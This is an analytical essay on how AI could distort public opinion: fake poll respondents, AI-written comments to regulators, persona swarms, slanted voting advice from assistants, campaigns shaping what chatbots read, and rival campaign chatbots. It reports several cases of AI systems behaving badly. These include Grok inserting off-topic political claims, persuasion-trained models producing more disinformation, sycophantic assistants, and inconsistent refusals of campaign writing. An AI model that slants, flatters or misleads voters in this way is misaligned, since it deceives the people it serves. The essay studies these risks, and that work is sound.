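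Very few fake respondents could mislead the public about a close race. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead amounts to 16 people, so adding 17 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it. Westwood found that in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign, between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed who was ahead. Averaging polls does not fully solve the problem. In a simulation of ten polls, adding fewer than 30 fake respondents to each of five was enough to turn a narrow lead into an apparent tie.

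This argument is weakest on how the fakes would get into the poll. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and three colleagues (2026) object that passing a quality check is much easier than surviving in a managed panel, where companies track each member's history and devices and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can verify the results. Two of the five have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that runs such a panel, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their objection about panels is still a good one, and Westwood partly concedes it, noting that an operator's accounts would have to be selected for the survey and that polls that recruit by random dialling or postal address are probably immune.

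AI-written responses currently seem rare in online surveys, but their share varies by survey company. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a Prolific-funded study of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies. Fewer than 1% contained text that a human probably hadn't written. At a thirteenth company, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses.

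Whether fake respondents all favor the same side matters more than their share of the sample. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that much survey fraud comes from people who only want the payment. If 16% of respondents answered a two-way question at random, a true lead of 10 points would shrink only to 8.4. But if just 1% of a 1,600-person sample were working for one side, those 16 people could wipe out a one-point lead. A contamination rate below 1% is therefore much less reassuring about political manipulation than about fraud for money.

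An election eventually exposes a false poll about candidates. A poll about pensions or planning law may be the only one on the subject, and there may be no vote to compare it with, so a legislator who reads that 60% of constituents oppose a measure has little to check that figure against.

### Comments and letters to officials

Public consultations are even easier to distort than polls because officials hear from whoever chooses to respond. This was true before modern AI. When the American communications regulator consulted the public on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that almost 18 million were fake.

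Those campaigns relied on stock phrases and borrowed names, but AI can word every letter differently. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI-written letters would fool legislators. They sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 members of American state legislatures, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model now several generations out of date. The response rate was less than two percentage points lower for the AI-written emails. An office may answer a letter without believing it is genuine, so this doesn't prove that anyone was fooled.

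In the most relevant recent case, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in part of southern California, considered rules in June 2025 that would have added fees to gas-powered water heaters and furnaces. Its staff estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The agency received more than 20,000 comments opposing them, while a typical agenda item attracts fewer than half a dozen comments. The board rejected the proposal by seven votes to five.

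A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the comments to CiviClick, which describes itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. The agency's security staff contacted a small sample of the supposed authors. Of the five who replied, two confirmed they had sent a comment and three knew nothing about it. In March 2026, state legislators asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

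The evidence is too limited to be sure that this case fits the scenario. There were only five replies, and even if they were a random sample, the true share of disowned comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. At the low end, 3,000 people's names would still have appeared on letters they hadn't written. It is also unclear what the AI did. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region, and its software may mostly have helped willing residents write letters, which is legitimate and possibly good.

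The comments may not have decided the vote, although agency insiders thought they almost certainly influenced it. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over the rules, almost 40 local governments opposed them, and many residents came to the meeting worried about the cost. The margin was two votes, so any of these might have been enough to decide it.

CiviClick's campaign wasn't a swarm as Schroeder and colleagues define it, since no personas talked to anyone or adapted to what people said. The board still had no good way to tell how many of the 20,000 were real, and an official who suspects that most letters are fake may start to ignore the genuine ones too. That would harm deliberation even if no fake letter ever changed a decision.

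### The problem of reach

Sceptics argue, with good reason, that hardly anyone reads fake accounts. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge the main evidence. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. A decade later, Doppelgänger's posts drew little genuine engagement despite 150,000 quotes. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of such campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

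If all 80,000 of the Iranian network's followers were real American adults, they would make up about 0.03% of the adult population. And if each had shifted by 12.9 points, as people did right after a full conversation with an AI, the national average would have moved by less than a hundredth of a point.

Schroeder and colleagues reply that human operators could not afford to work at the speed and scale that AI allows. This answers only part of the objection. The 2016 operation's problem was at least partly that most people never saw its posts, and posting more doesn't fix that. Agents that join existing conversations and earn a following might solve that problem. This is the new part of the swarm idea, but no documented campaign has yet done it on a scale that would matter nationally. Some operators seem to prefer a few credible voices to a crowd. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting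 AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had shut down Russian and Iranian operations built around invented journalists and a fake think tank.

The objection is much weaker for polls and consultations. Seventeen fake answers can reverse a close poll, and newspapers then spread the result for free. In southern California, the audience that mattered was the twelve board members who voted. The Iranian agents' habit of tagging politicians also makes more sense if the operators cared less about the public than about what politicians believed the public wanted. By the 2030s, faked opinion therefore looks like a serious threat to low-profile decisions where few people normally speak up, but the threat to national elections looks doubtful unless agents become much better at winning an audience.

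### Early signs

Researchers with access to a platform's data would have stronger evidence of faked public opinion if they found AI agents that had spent months in real communities and got most of their replies from real people. They would also need to show that members' beliefs about what their neighbours think had shifted, compared with those of members of similar communities without agents. A rising number of account removals would be weak evidence, because better detection would also increase removals.

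Regulators could get an answer sooner. An agency that receives an unusually large number of comments could write to a random sample of the people named as senders and publish how many confirm that they sent their comments. A few hundred replies would give a reasonable estimate. If the share who deny sending them rises from year to year, and rises most on decisions where an industry has a lot of money at stake, faked opinion is spreading as the scenario predicts.

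The main sign of faked poll responses would be a change in the gap between surveys that anyone can join online and surveys that recruit people by postal address. The two have always differed somewhat, for ordinary reasons. But if the online results on one contested issue suddenly shifted, always in the same direction, while the address-based results did not, the change would be hard to explain unless someone was submitting fake answers.

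## What if people take their politics from a few AI assistants?

Unlike operators of fake accounts, AI assistants don't have to find an audience. In this scenario, a handful of them become the usual place to ask what a candidate stands for or what a ballot measure would do. If an assistant misreads a pension bill, leans slightly towards one party or starts following a new instruction from its owner, everyone who asks gets the same mistake or slant at about the same time.

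Newspapers have slants too, but anyone can buy a copy and see what its readers saw. Conversations with an assistant are private, so outsiders can only ask it their own questions and guess what it tells other people. Şimşek, in *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, describes AI systems as information gatekeepers that select, rank and summarise what people read, and often obscure the sources.

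An assistant can be politically slanted because its training produced a leaning nobody chose, because its owner steers it, or because outsiders shape the material it draws on. The evidence and possible remedies differ for each cause. How much any of them matters depends on how many people ask assistants about politics.

### How many voters ask

By June 2026, about half of American adults used AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and 44% used ChatGPT, according to Pew figures in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Estimates of political use vary widely. In a Rainey Center poll described in the newsletter Anchor Change, 9% of voters said they had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. The head of the National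 Conference on Citizenship said 25% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate while deciding how to vote, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report from late October.

These polls asked different questions, so they don't establish a rising trend. Also, not everyone who asks chatbots about politics uses them to decide how to vote. CSIS's *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?* reports that 9% of respondents in Britain had used chatbots for political information, but only 4.5% had used them to help choose whom to vote for. In the same survey, 14.1% said they would be open to using chatbots that way in future, which is more relevant to the 2030s.

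Conversation records suggest that people rarely ask an assistant to make political choices for them. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations with its assistant, Claude, from a single week. In the United States, 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for, or roughly one in 50 election conversations. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which used data from April and May and a narrower definition of politics, similarly found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

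*Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections, ten times the share a few weeks earlier. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding when it came to judicial races and ballot measures.

A small share of conversations can still involve many people. If the average user has 20 conversations a week, 0.51% of them is about one election conversation a week for every ten users. Claude's users may also differ from ChatGPT's, who are far more numerous, and these analyses include no comparable figures from OpenAI.

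Many more voters see AI answers without opening a chatbot. States United cites Pew's finding that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries above their search results. These readers did not choose an AI adviser, and many may not think they have one.

### How accurate the answers are

AI assistants have quickly become more accurate on routine questions about elections. States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search about matters such as registration deadlines, voting by post and who was running. In autumn 2025, it found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In early 2026, it found no errors in either.

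When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT still left out candidates 88.9% of the time. Arizona was the hardest case, with at least nine declared candidates and more still filing. Omission may hurt a candidate more than a factual error, because a voter who has never heard of someone has no reason to check whether the assistant left them out.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports worse results from a harder test. In June 2026, the researchers asked six assistants about voting rules in ten American states, chosen partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute. In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or wrong, and another 16% left out something a voter needed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, while Meta's Muse Spark did so 61% of the time and twice gave the election date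 as November 4, a day late. Across all six assistants, 71% of answers were accurate and complete in English, compared with 55% in Spanish. The researchers asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through developers' interfaces, which may lack some of the safeguards in the consumer apps.

The company Forum AI, which tested four chatbots on more than 3,100 news questions, reported the highest error rate. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

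| Test | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States United | Routine voting questions in three states | 0% with a factual error |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting rules in ten difficult states, in English | 12% outdated or wrong |
| Forum AI | Questions about elections, within a wider news test | Almost 36% with a factual error |

Much of this spread probably comes from differences between the questions rather than between the assistants. A question about a registration deadline has one official answer, while a question about a current dispute gives an assistant many more chances to get a detail wrong. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI also said the most professional-looking answers were the most likely to contain buried errors. If that is right, users can't judge an answer's accuracy by how professional it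 looks.

Of the problems in this scenario, factual errors will probably shrink the most by the 2030s. They are easy to measure, and companies have good reason to fix them. A political leaning is harder to fix because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

### Do assistants recommend candidates?

Some AI assistants will help users decide how to vote if given a little information. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a voter in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The assistant told him that it shouldn't say how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates using criteria he chose. In practice, this can differ little from a recommendation, because someone who has listed their priorities and read a comparison that favours one candidate hardly needs to be told how to vote.

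In the most detailed test, *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent five models 36,300 queries on behalf of invented voters during Japan's 2026 general election. The voters' profiles varied by gender, region and type of area, and each included at most one policy opinion. When a profile had no opinion, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini refused to name a party 55% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 66% of the time. Across all the profiles, no model refused more than about 20% of the time, so one opinion was usually enough to get an answer.

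That opinion also largely determined which party the models recommended. When the invented voter opposed amending the constitution, the chance that a model would recommend the Japanese Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Models from three competing companies all tended to pick the Communists, even though two smaller parties were equally left-wing on that issue and a larger party also stood left of centre. Four more powerful models showed the same pattern after the election.

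A real voter would usually mention more than one issue, which might spread the recommendations over more parties. The result is still a good example of what the scenario requires, because left-wing voters who asked several assistants for a second opinion would probably have heard the same party's name each time.

### Leanings that nobody chose

Researchers have mostly found that assistants lean left. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues used a candidate test from Denmark's 2022 election to place several widely used models in the political centre or to the left of it, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). When the researchers asked whom to vote for, all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties.

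However, a position on a left-right scale doesn't reliably predict the advice a voter will get. In Japan, three of the five models usually named the conservative governing party when the profile gave no opinion, but favoured the Communists when it included certain left-wing views. Testing only one kind of user would have led to the wrong conclusion about the others.

Researchers can test an assistant without arguing over what is neutral by asking it questions that have a right answer. Before Hungary's election, Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of beliefs that matched particular parties' positions and asked for the best fit. A wrong match is an error whatever one thinks of the parties. This preliminary study concluded that neither assistant gave reliable guidance.

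Assistants may also lean towards whatever the user already thinks. The West Virginia voter called ChatGPT "a people pleaser", and Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on society, told NPR that users could come away more confident without having learned much. An assistant that agrees with everybody deprives people of the objections they would hear in an argument with a neighbour, even if it doesn't push the electorate in one direction.

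### Steering by the owner

The best-known case of apparent steering came in May 2025, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions, so it is not clear that the company's leadership wanted it. But the change reached users immediately, without retraining the model. People noticed because the replies were off topic. If Grok had slanted only its answers to questions about South Africa, each user would have seen one plausible answer and had nothing to compare it with.

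Owners also shape political answers openly. Fortune (2025) reports that in November 2025 Anthropic described how it trains Claude for "political even-handedness", while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI". Treating rival views equally is a reasonable aim, and publishing the method lets critics test it. But somebody still has to decide which views count as serious rivals, and a government that can pressure a few companies could influence that decision for most users at once.

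The owner of an AI assistant can change what voters learn without a political aim. Around February 2, 2026, while States United was running its tests, Google began replacing its written answers to election questions with lists of links. The share of answers that mentioned the state's official election website fell from 55.6% to zero, although the answers contained more links overall. Spot checks suggested that Google still gave written answers to questions on other subjects. Google may well have made the change to avoid errors, such as misstated deadlines, but no election official had any say in it.

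### Shaping what assistants read

Assistants search the web before they answer many political questions, so a campaign can influence an answer by changing what the search finds. Consultants call this generative engine optimisation. Reuters obtained a pitch from a firm called Visigent to the campaign of Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. As The Jerusalem Post reports, the firm proposed to:

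- create hundreds of policy pages designed for chatbots to pick up
- buy placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and produce material for Reddit and YouTube
- track the chatbots' answers and keep altering the content until they reflected the candidate's platform.

Fees for this kind of work run from hundreds of dollars a month to tens of thousands. The Minogue campaign didn't respond to Reuters, and consultants' sales pitches don't show whether their methods work. Much of this work is ordinary campaigning, since candidates are supposed to publish their policies. The paid placements are more troubling because the original page may carry a label saying that somebody paid for it, but the label can disappear when an assistant summarizes the page in one line.

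The same methods can help voters. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transport board in the Denver area who found that chatbots gave uncertain answers about whether the office existed. He got himself and his opponents profiles on Ballotpedia, an election reference site, so that chatbots would recognise the race.

The Denver case also shows how little may be written about a minor office. Researchers call such a gap a data void, and de la Fuente and colleagues cite earlier work in which hostile actors influenced chatbots by targeting subjects with few authoritative sources. A new web page about a transport board may be most of what an assistant can find, whereas one about the American presidency competes with millions of others. Anthropic found that people were also most willing to ask for help deciding on these low-profile contests.

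Miyazaki and Hall think something like this explains their result in Japan, although nobody there needed to target chatbots. The Communist Party keeps its website and newspaper open to AI systems, while major Japanese news organisations block them. The models often cited the party's site and classified its newspaper as independent journalism. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The Grok models had the strongest tendency to recommend the Communists to opponents of constitutional change, even though the version of Grok that searched only the web cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source. Some of the pattern may come from training, or from the party's association with that issue.

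Propaganda sites have had less success with well-known falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. In the ten-state test, no model endorsed misleading claims about elections more than 4% of the time. Both tests used claims already in circulation, which fact-checkers have usually written about. Chatbots would be much less likely to reject a new falsehood about a county judge, and the Kremlin is not the most likely source of such a claim.

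### Does a slanted assistant move its users?

AI assistants can influence people's politics, though the size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain. Miyazaki and Hall cite earlier experiments in which biased AI affected people's political decisions. Assistants can also persuade people without being instructed to, as the spoken conversations about feminism showed.

The eight-week stealth experiment found almost no effect, but the subject had to come up before its assistant could influence anyone. A voter who asks about a ballot measure has already raised the subject and may have no firm opinion. That situation is closer to the same researchers' paid conversations about social media, where an undisclosed slant worked better.

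Even a small effect could decide a close race. Suppose 15% of voters ask an assistant about the two candidates, and its slant leads one in 20 of them to switch to the candidate it favors. That would move 0.75% of the vote and change the gap between the candidates by 1.5 points. If half of all voters asked, the gap would change by 5 points. Both figures assume that every assistant slants the same way and that users don't correct for it.

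An AI assistant can leave users better informed but with a slanted view, because a set of true facts can still be one-sided. A study by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, is reassuring about accuracy. Participants researched four political issues during an election, using either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent, even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be more persuasive.

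### Would everyone get the same answer?

The scenario requires heavy use, few suppliers, similar answers, and users who neither switch assistants nor check the answers. Heavy use is the most plausible of these conditions, given the growth since 2024 and the number of people who already read AI summaries. The market is also concentrated. ChatGPT is much more widely used than other chatbots in the United States, and Google shows its AI summaries to people who never chose to use a chatbot.

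The evidence on whether assistants give similar answers is mixed. In Japan, competing companies' models converged on one party. In the ten-state test, GPT-5.5 was right on many questions that Muse Spark got wrong, so a user who consulted both would often have noticed a conflict. Similarity may depend on the models' sources, because models with different weaknesses make different mistakes, while those that rely on the same few web pages will tend to repeat the same ones. Better models could therefore make fewer errors but agree more often on the ones that remain.

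People don't seem to check AI answers much. Şimşek cites research in which users were nearly twice as likely to follow links to sources when Google showed no AI summary. In a poll reported by Anchor Change, 43% of people who had used or might use AI for political information said they would use it to check facts. Since these people would be using the assistant to check other sources, they would need yet another source to catch its mistakes.

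Researchers could watch for this scenario by asking every major assistant the same questions each week, on behalf of a fixed set of invented voters, and publishing the answers. An early sign would be different companies' assistants giving more similar recommendations while more voters name an assistant as their main source of political information. A sudden change in the answers could provide stronger evidence. If an update made assistants describe one judicial candidate more favourably, and that candidate then gained support among people who voted after the update but not among those who voted before it, the assistants would be a likely cause.

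### Better than what voters had before?

Voters have never had neutral information, and for many offices they have had almost no information at all. Several people who spoke to NPR used chatbots for those races because the news hardly covered them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Rand, one of the researchers who measured how persuasive AI can be, used an AI before a school board election. He gave it an hour-long video of a campaign forum, which few voters would have watched in full, and asked which candidates best matched his views.

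An experiment during the 2024 campaign gives this argument some support. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports a test of an AI voter guide that drew on Ballotpedia's nonpartisan data, with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. People who used the guide chose candidates closer to their own policy views than people who used their preferred source of election information. Guide users also said they were more likely to vote and felt less hostile towards the other party. However, the result applies to a tool with vetted sources, and most people will use a general assistant that searches the open web.

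Whether a shared adviser improves a decision depends on what voters would know without it. An adviser that is right 70% of the time is better than guessing. But if each voter would know even a little, and from different sources, then by the logic of the jury example a large electorate could do better without the adviser. Voters are closer to guessing in obscure contests, so assistants could do the most good there, but those are also the contests where a campaign can most cheaply shape the assistants' answers.

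Companies could improve those odds with fairly ordinary changes, such as listing every candidate and directing people to official sources. When States United asked ChatGPT where to vote, it mentioned the state's election website in 88% of its answers, because it can't look up a person's polling place itself. On States United's other questions, it did so only about a third of the time.

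## Would rival AI persuaders cancel each other out?

A shared assistant with a slant pushes all its users the same way, but rival election campaigns push voters in opposite directions. Their effects cancel out only if the rivals have equally persuasive AI, reach equally many people, are equally free to mislead, and talk to the same voters. A common reply to worries about AI campaigning, that the net effect is zero if every side has the same tools, assumes all four conditions. The American midterms of November 2026 give some idea of how realistic they are.

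### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns mostly used conversational AI in text messages. A person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, as Javaid (2026) explains in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. One supplier, Convos, worked for 10 campaigns in 2025 and about 50 in the first half of 2026. Another, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. The company put its reply rate at 5% to 10%, so its conversation count probably includes only the longer exchanges.

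Some campaigns use these conversations mainly to find out what voters care about. Convos tells its clients which questions and frustrations come up most often, according to Deseret News (2026).

The best-documented case is Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, before the midterms. A group called Defend Our Courts hired Convos to text 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, on behalf of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The message described its sender as "a virtual assistant" and offered to answer questions. Just over 10,000 people, or about 1%, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

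Taylor won, but the chatbot probably contributed little. Vorpahl and Howell (2026) call the contest one of the most lopsided statewide races in years. Even if one in five of the people who replied had switched sides, about the best result in survey experiments, Taylor would have gained only about 2,000 votes. The published figures from 2026 count texts and replies, not changed votes. Defend Our Courts could have learned more about the chatbot's effect by leaving a random tenth of its list untexted and polling both groups afterwards.

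Campaigns used AI mostly behind the scenes. In a survey of political consultants, 57% said they used AI daily, up from 34% a year earlier, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). They used it largely to draft emails, scripts and advertisements. The Post found 39 congressional candidates who reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. OpenAI's largest political customer, the Republican National Committee, had spent only about $9,700.

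### A simple contest

Suppose campaigns A and B argue opposite sides of a policy question, and their AI systems are equally persuasive. Then:

net shift towards A = (share reached by A − share reached by B) × effect per person

The table's figures for reach are invented, but its effects come from Hackenburg and colleagues, who measured 12.9 points straight after a conversation and 1.9 points five to ten months later.

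| A's reach | B's reach | Net shift months later (points) | Net shift straight afterwards (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 30% | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 0% | 0.8 | 5.2 |

These campaigns reach far more people than any chatbot did in 2026, so rival chatbots have had very little to cancel up to now.

Even with equal reach, the result depends on timing. If both campaigns reach 30% of voters, but A does so in spring and B just before the vote, B ends up 3.3 points ahead. Both campaigns therefore have good reason to save their conversations for the last few days, when journalists and opponents have the least time to respond.

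Many voters can also change their views even when the average effect is zero. If each campaign reaches a random 30% of voters, 9% of the electorate hears both sides, 21% hears only A and another 21% hears only B. So about four-fifths of the voters reached hear only one side. The overlap would be larger if both campaigns texted the same list of undecided voters, and smaller if each contacted only its own supporters.

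It is hard to predict whether this would divide the public further. Chatbots in the 2024 election experiment mainly shifted the views of people who opposed the candidate they promoted, so campaigns that sought out those voters might bring the two camps closer together. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents an economic model of leaders who can cheaply reshape public opinion. In the model, a leader who expects a rival to use the same technology later has a reason to move opinion to where the rival will find it hardest to shift. Depending on the circumstances, that can make the public more or less polarised.

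### When people hear both sides

In classic experiments on competing messages, published in 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people different combinations of arguments about issues such as limits on urban growth. Equally strong arguments on opposite sides tended to offset each other. But a strong argument beat a weak one, and an argument's strength mattered more than how often people heard it. In 2010, they reported that when the two sides' messages arrived weeks apart, many people gave more weight to the later one. People who had formed a firm opinion when they heard the first message were less affected by the second.

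More recent experiments have set AI systems against each other in front of human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AI systems or a session with a single AI adviser. Judges were significantly more accurate after a debate. Most of the benefit went to those who started with mainstream views. Sceptics improved from 62% to 69% correct with a debate and from 59% to 64% with one adviser, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

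*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used a similar design, with 200 debates in which one AI system defended a true statement and the other a false one. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. The debates helped human judges correct themselves.

This is better than cancelling out, which would leave people no more accurate than before. But the researchers guaranteed conditions that campaigns don't. Both debaters addressed the same person, at the same length, and each could read and answer what the other had said. The questions also had correct answers, which many political questions lack.

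A candidate can watch an opponent's television advertisement and reply to it, but never sees what the opponent's chatbot told a voter in private. When two chatbots talk to the same voter on different days, the conditions are closer to those of the 2010 experiments, in which the latest message often had the advantage.

### Unequal tools

Republican campaigns adopted AI faster than Democratic ones. In March 2026, 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones used it daily, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Google's Gemini. However, the gap in daily use is weak evidence of which party persuades more voters with AI, and the Wisconsin chatbot worked for the liberal side.

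A gap like this may not last, because campaigns feel pressure to match their rivals. Katie Harbath, a technology consultant and former Meta executive, told the Post that people on the left were asking why they weren't using AI if the right was. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters despite describing himself as "personally pretty against AI".

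The gap could matter while it lasts. Going by the experiments with expert persuaders, if campaign A uses AI and campaign B uses skilled human persuaders, and each reaches 30% of voters just before the vote, A gains about 1.7 points. The advantage would also depend on the subject. AI's lead over people ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten policy issues that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. In practice, B would probably also reach fewer voters, since it would have to recruit and pay its persuaders.

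Giving both sides AI doesn't make them equally persuasive either. In the newer of the two experiments by Chen and colleagues, the most persuasive model won over almost 60% more participants than the least persuasive. Even if both sides use the same model, it may help one more than the other. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their leanings. The judge in those debates was another AI, though, so voters might react differently.

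The 2024 election experiment offers weak evidence of such an imbalance among real voters. One candidate's chatbot moved the other side's supporters 1.6 points further than the rival chatbot did, though the difference could be due to chance. Science in Poland reports the larger gain for Harris, while Science News reports it for Trump. If the electorate were evenly split and everyone talked to the opposing side's chatbot, a difference of that size would leave one candidate 0.8 points ahead.

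### What suppliers allow

A campaign that relies on a commercial model can say only what the supplier lets the model write. OpenAI, for example, prohibits candidates from using its tools to generate advertisements, although two candidates stated in official filings that they had used their subscriptions for advertising. When the Post tested the rules in the summer of 2026, ChatGPT wrote fundraising texts aimed at mothers for a female veteran candidate, but refused the same request a few weeks later. It also wrote a fundraising email for a named candidate, then declined to do it again later the same day.

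Rules that apply equally to both sides can still leave a contest balanced. Inconsistent enforcement is worse because it rewards whichever campaign is more willing to keep trying after being blocked. It also makes planning difficult, because a campaign could lose its chatbot a week before an election and have little time to replace it.

OpenAI used this power as early as 2023, when it stopped the Washington company FiscalNote from pitching ChatGPT for some political work, Semafor reported. The dispute involved a product that well-funded interests use to send hundreds of millions of messages to elected officials. OpenAI did not object to another FiscalNote product, which coached grassroots groups on their email campaigns. A private company thus decided which kinds of advocacy deserved AI's help, though many people would agree with its decision.

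AI suppliers can influence a contest more easily by refusing a customer than by persuading voters themselves, because a refusal attracts far less attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* concludes that an AI company would have to argue openly to have much effect, which would risk a backlash from its users.

Freely downloadable models limit this leverage, because a campaign with capable engineers can make one persuasive enough to use instead of a commercial supplier's model. Campaigns without such engineers have fewer alternatives to commercial suppliers.

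### What a draw costs

Rival campaigns can end up evenly matched and still leave voters worse informed. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two small open models to write messages preferred by simulated voters. With the more effective training method, the trained version of Meta's Llama won about 55% of election contests against the untrained version. The share of its messages that another AI flagged as disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, even though the researchers had told it to stay truthful.

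If only one campaign trains its model this way, it gains a small advantage. If both do, the advantage should disappear, but each sends out more false messages than before, and neither can stop alone without falling behind. The increase in false messages was modest, and real voters might punish falsehoods more than simulated voters do. El and Zou checked their results with people only for sales pitches, and participants preferred the trained model's version 56% of the time.

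Accuracy rules may also affect the two sides unequally, since chatbots in the election studies were less accurate when they argued for candidates on the right. A strict rule would then restrict that side more, even if the supplier enforced it fairly, while a lax rule would let it make more inaccurate claims.

Checking private conversations is difficult. Even at a conservative estimate of ten factual claims per conversation, 20,000 conversations would contain 200,000 claims. Many would be repeats, especially from a chatbot like the one in Wisconsin, which drew only on material from Defend Our Courts. If campaigns published their chatbots' conversations with the voters' details removed, fact-checkers could cope with the repeats and opponents could answer the claims.

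Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that chatbots may also make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. Critics can later quote a promise that a candidate makes in a speech, but if a chatbot texts the same promise to one voter, it may be unclear whether the candidate promised anything.

Campaigns can also spend a lot to reach a draw, though the AI itself is cheap. Each campaign would spend between $3.6 million and $5.5 million to talk to 30% of five million voters, based on the costs per conversation that Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated. The two candidates in Wisconsin raised $6.5 million between them. Reaching voters would probably cost more if both sides were bidding for their attention.

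Voters' patience with campaign messages is limited too, and all campaigns depend on it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, people who imagined being contacted by an AI trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid campaign contact in future. If they act on that inclination, one campaign's chatbot makes it harder for every other campaign to get a reply, including those that send human volunteers. Jessica Alter, whose organisation Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that political texting worked until campaigns overused it.

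### Cheap advocacy for small groups

The best argument for AI campaigning is that it helps candidates with little money compete with wealthy campaigns, which already pay for consultants, researchers and advertising agencies. These candidates can now get a version of all three for the price of a subscription. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, notes that AI-made content can rival the sophistication of big-budget campaigns. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (Schneier on Security, 2025) predicts that AI will make the biggest difference for challengers to incumbents in safe seats.

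In California's June 2026 primary, for example, a congressional campaign with two engineers built its own system for canvassing, phone calls and data analysis. Its volunteers and staff knocked on more than 500,000 doors, and the campaign placed 1.5 million calls at about a quarter of the usual cost per call, according to Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026). Higher Ground Labs invests in campaign technology for the left, so it has an interest in success stories, and it gives no estimate of votes gained. But two people could hardly have built such a system a few years earlier.

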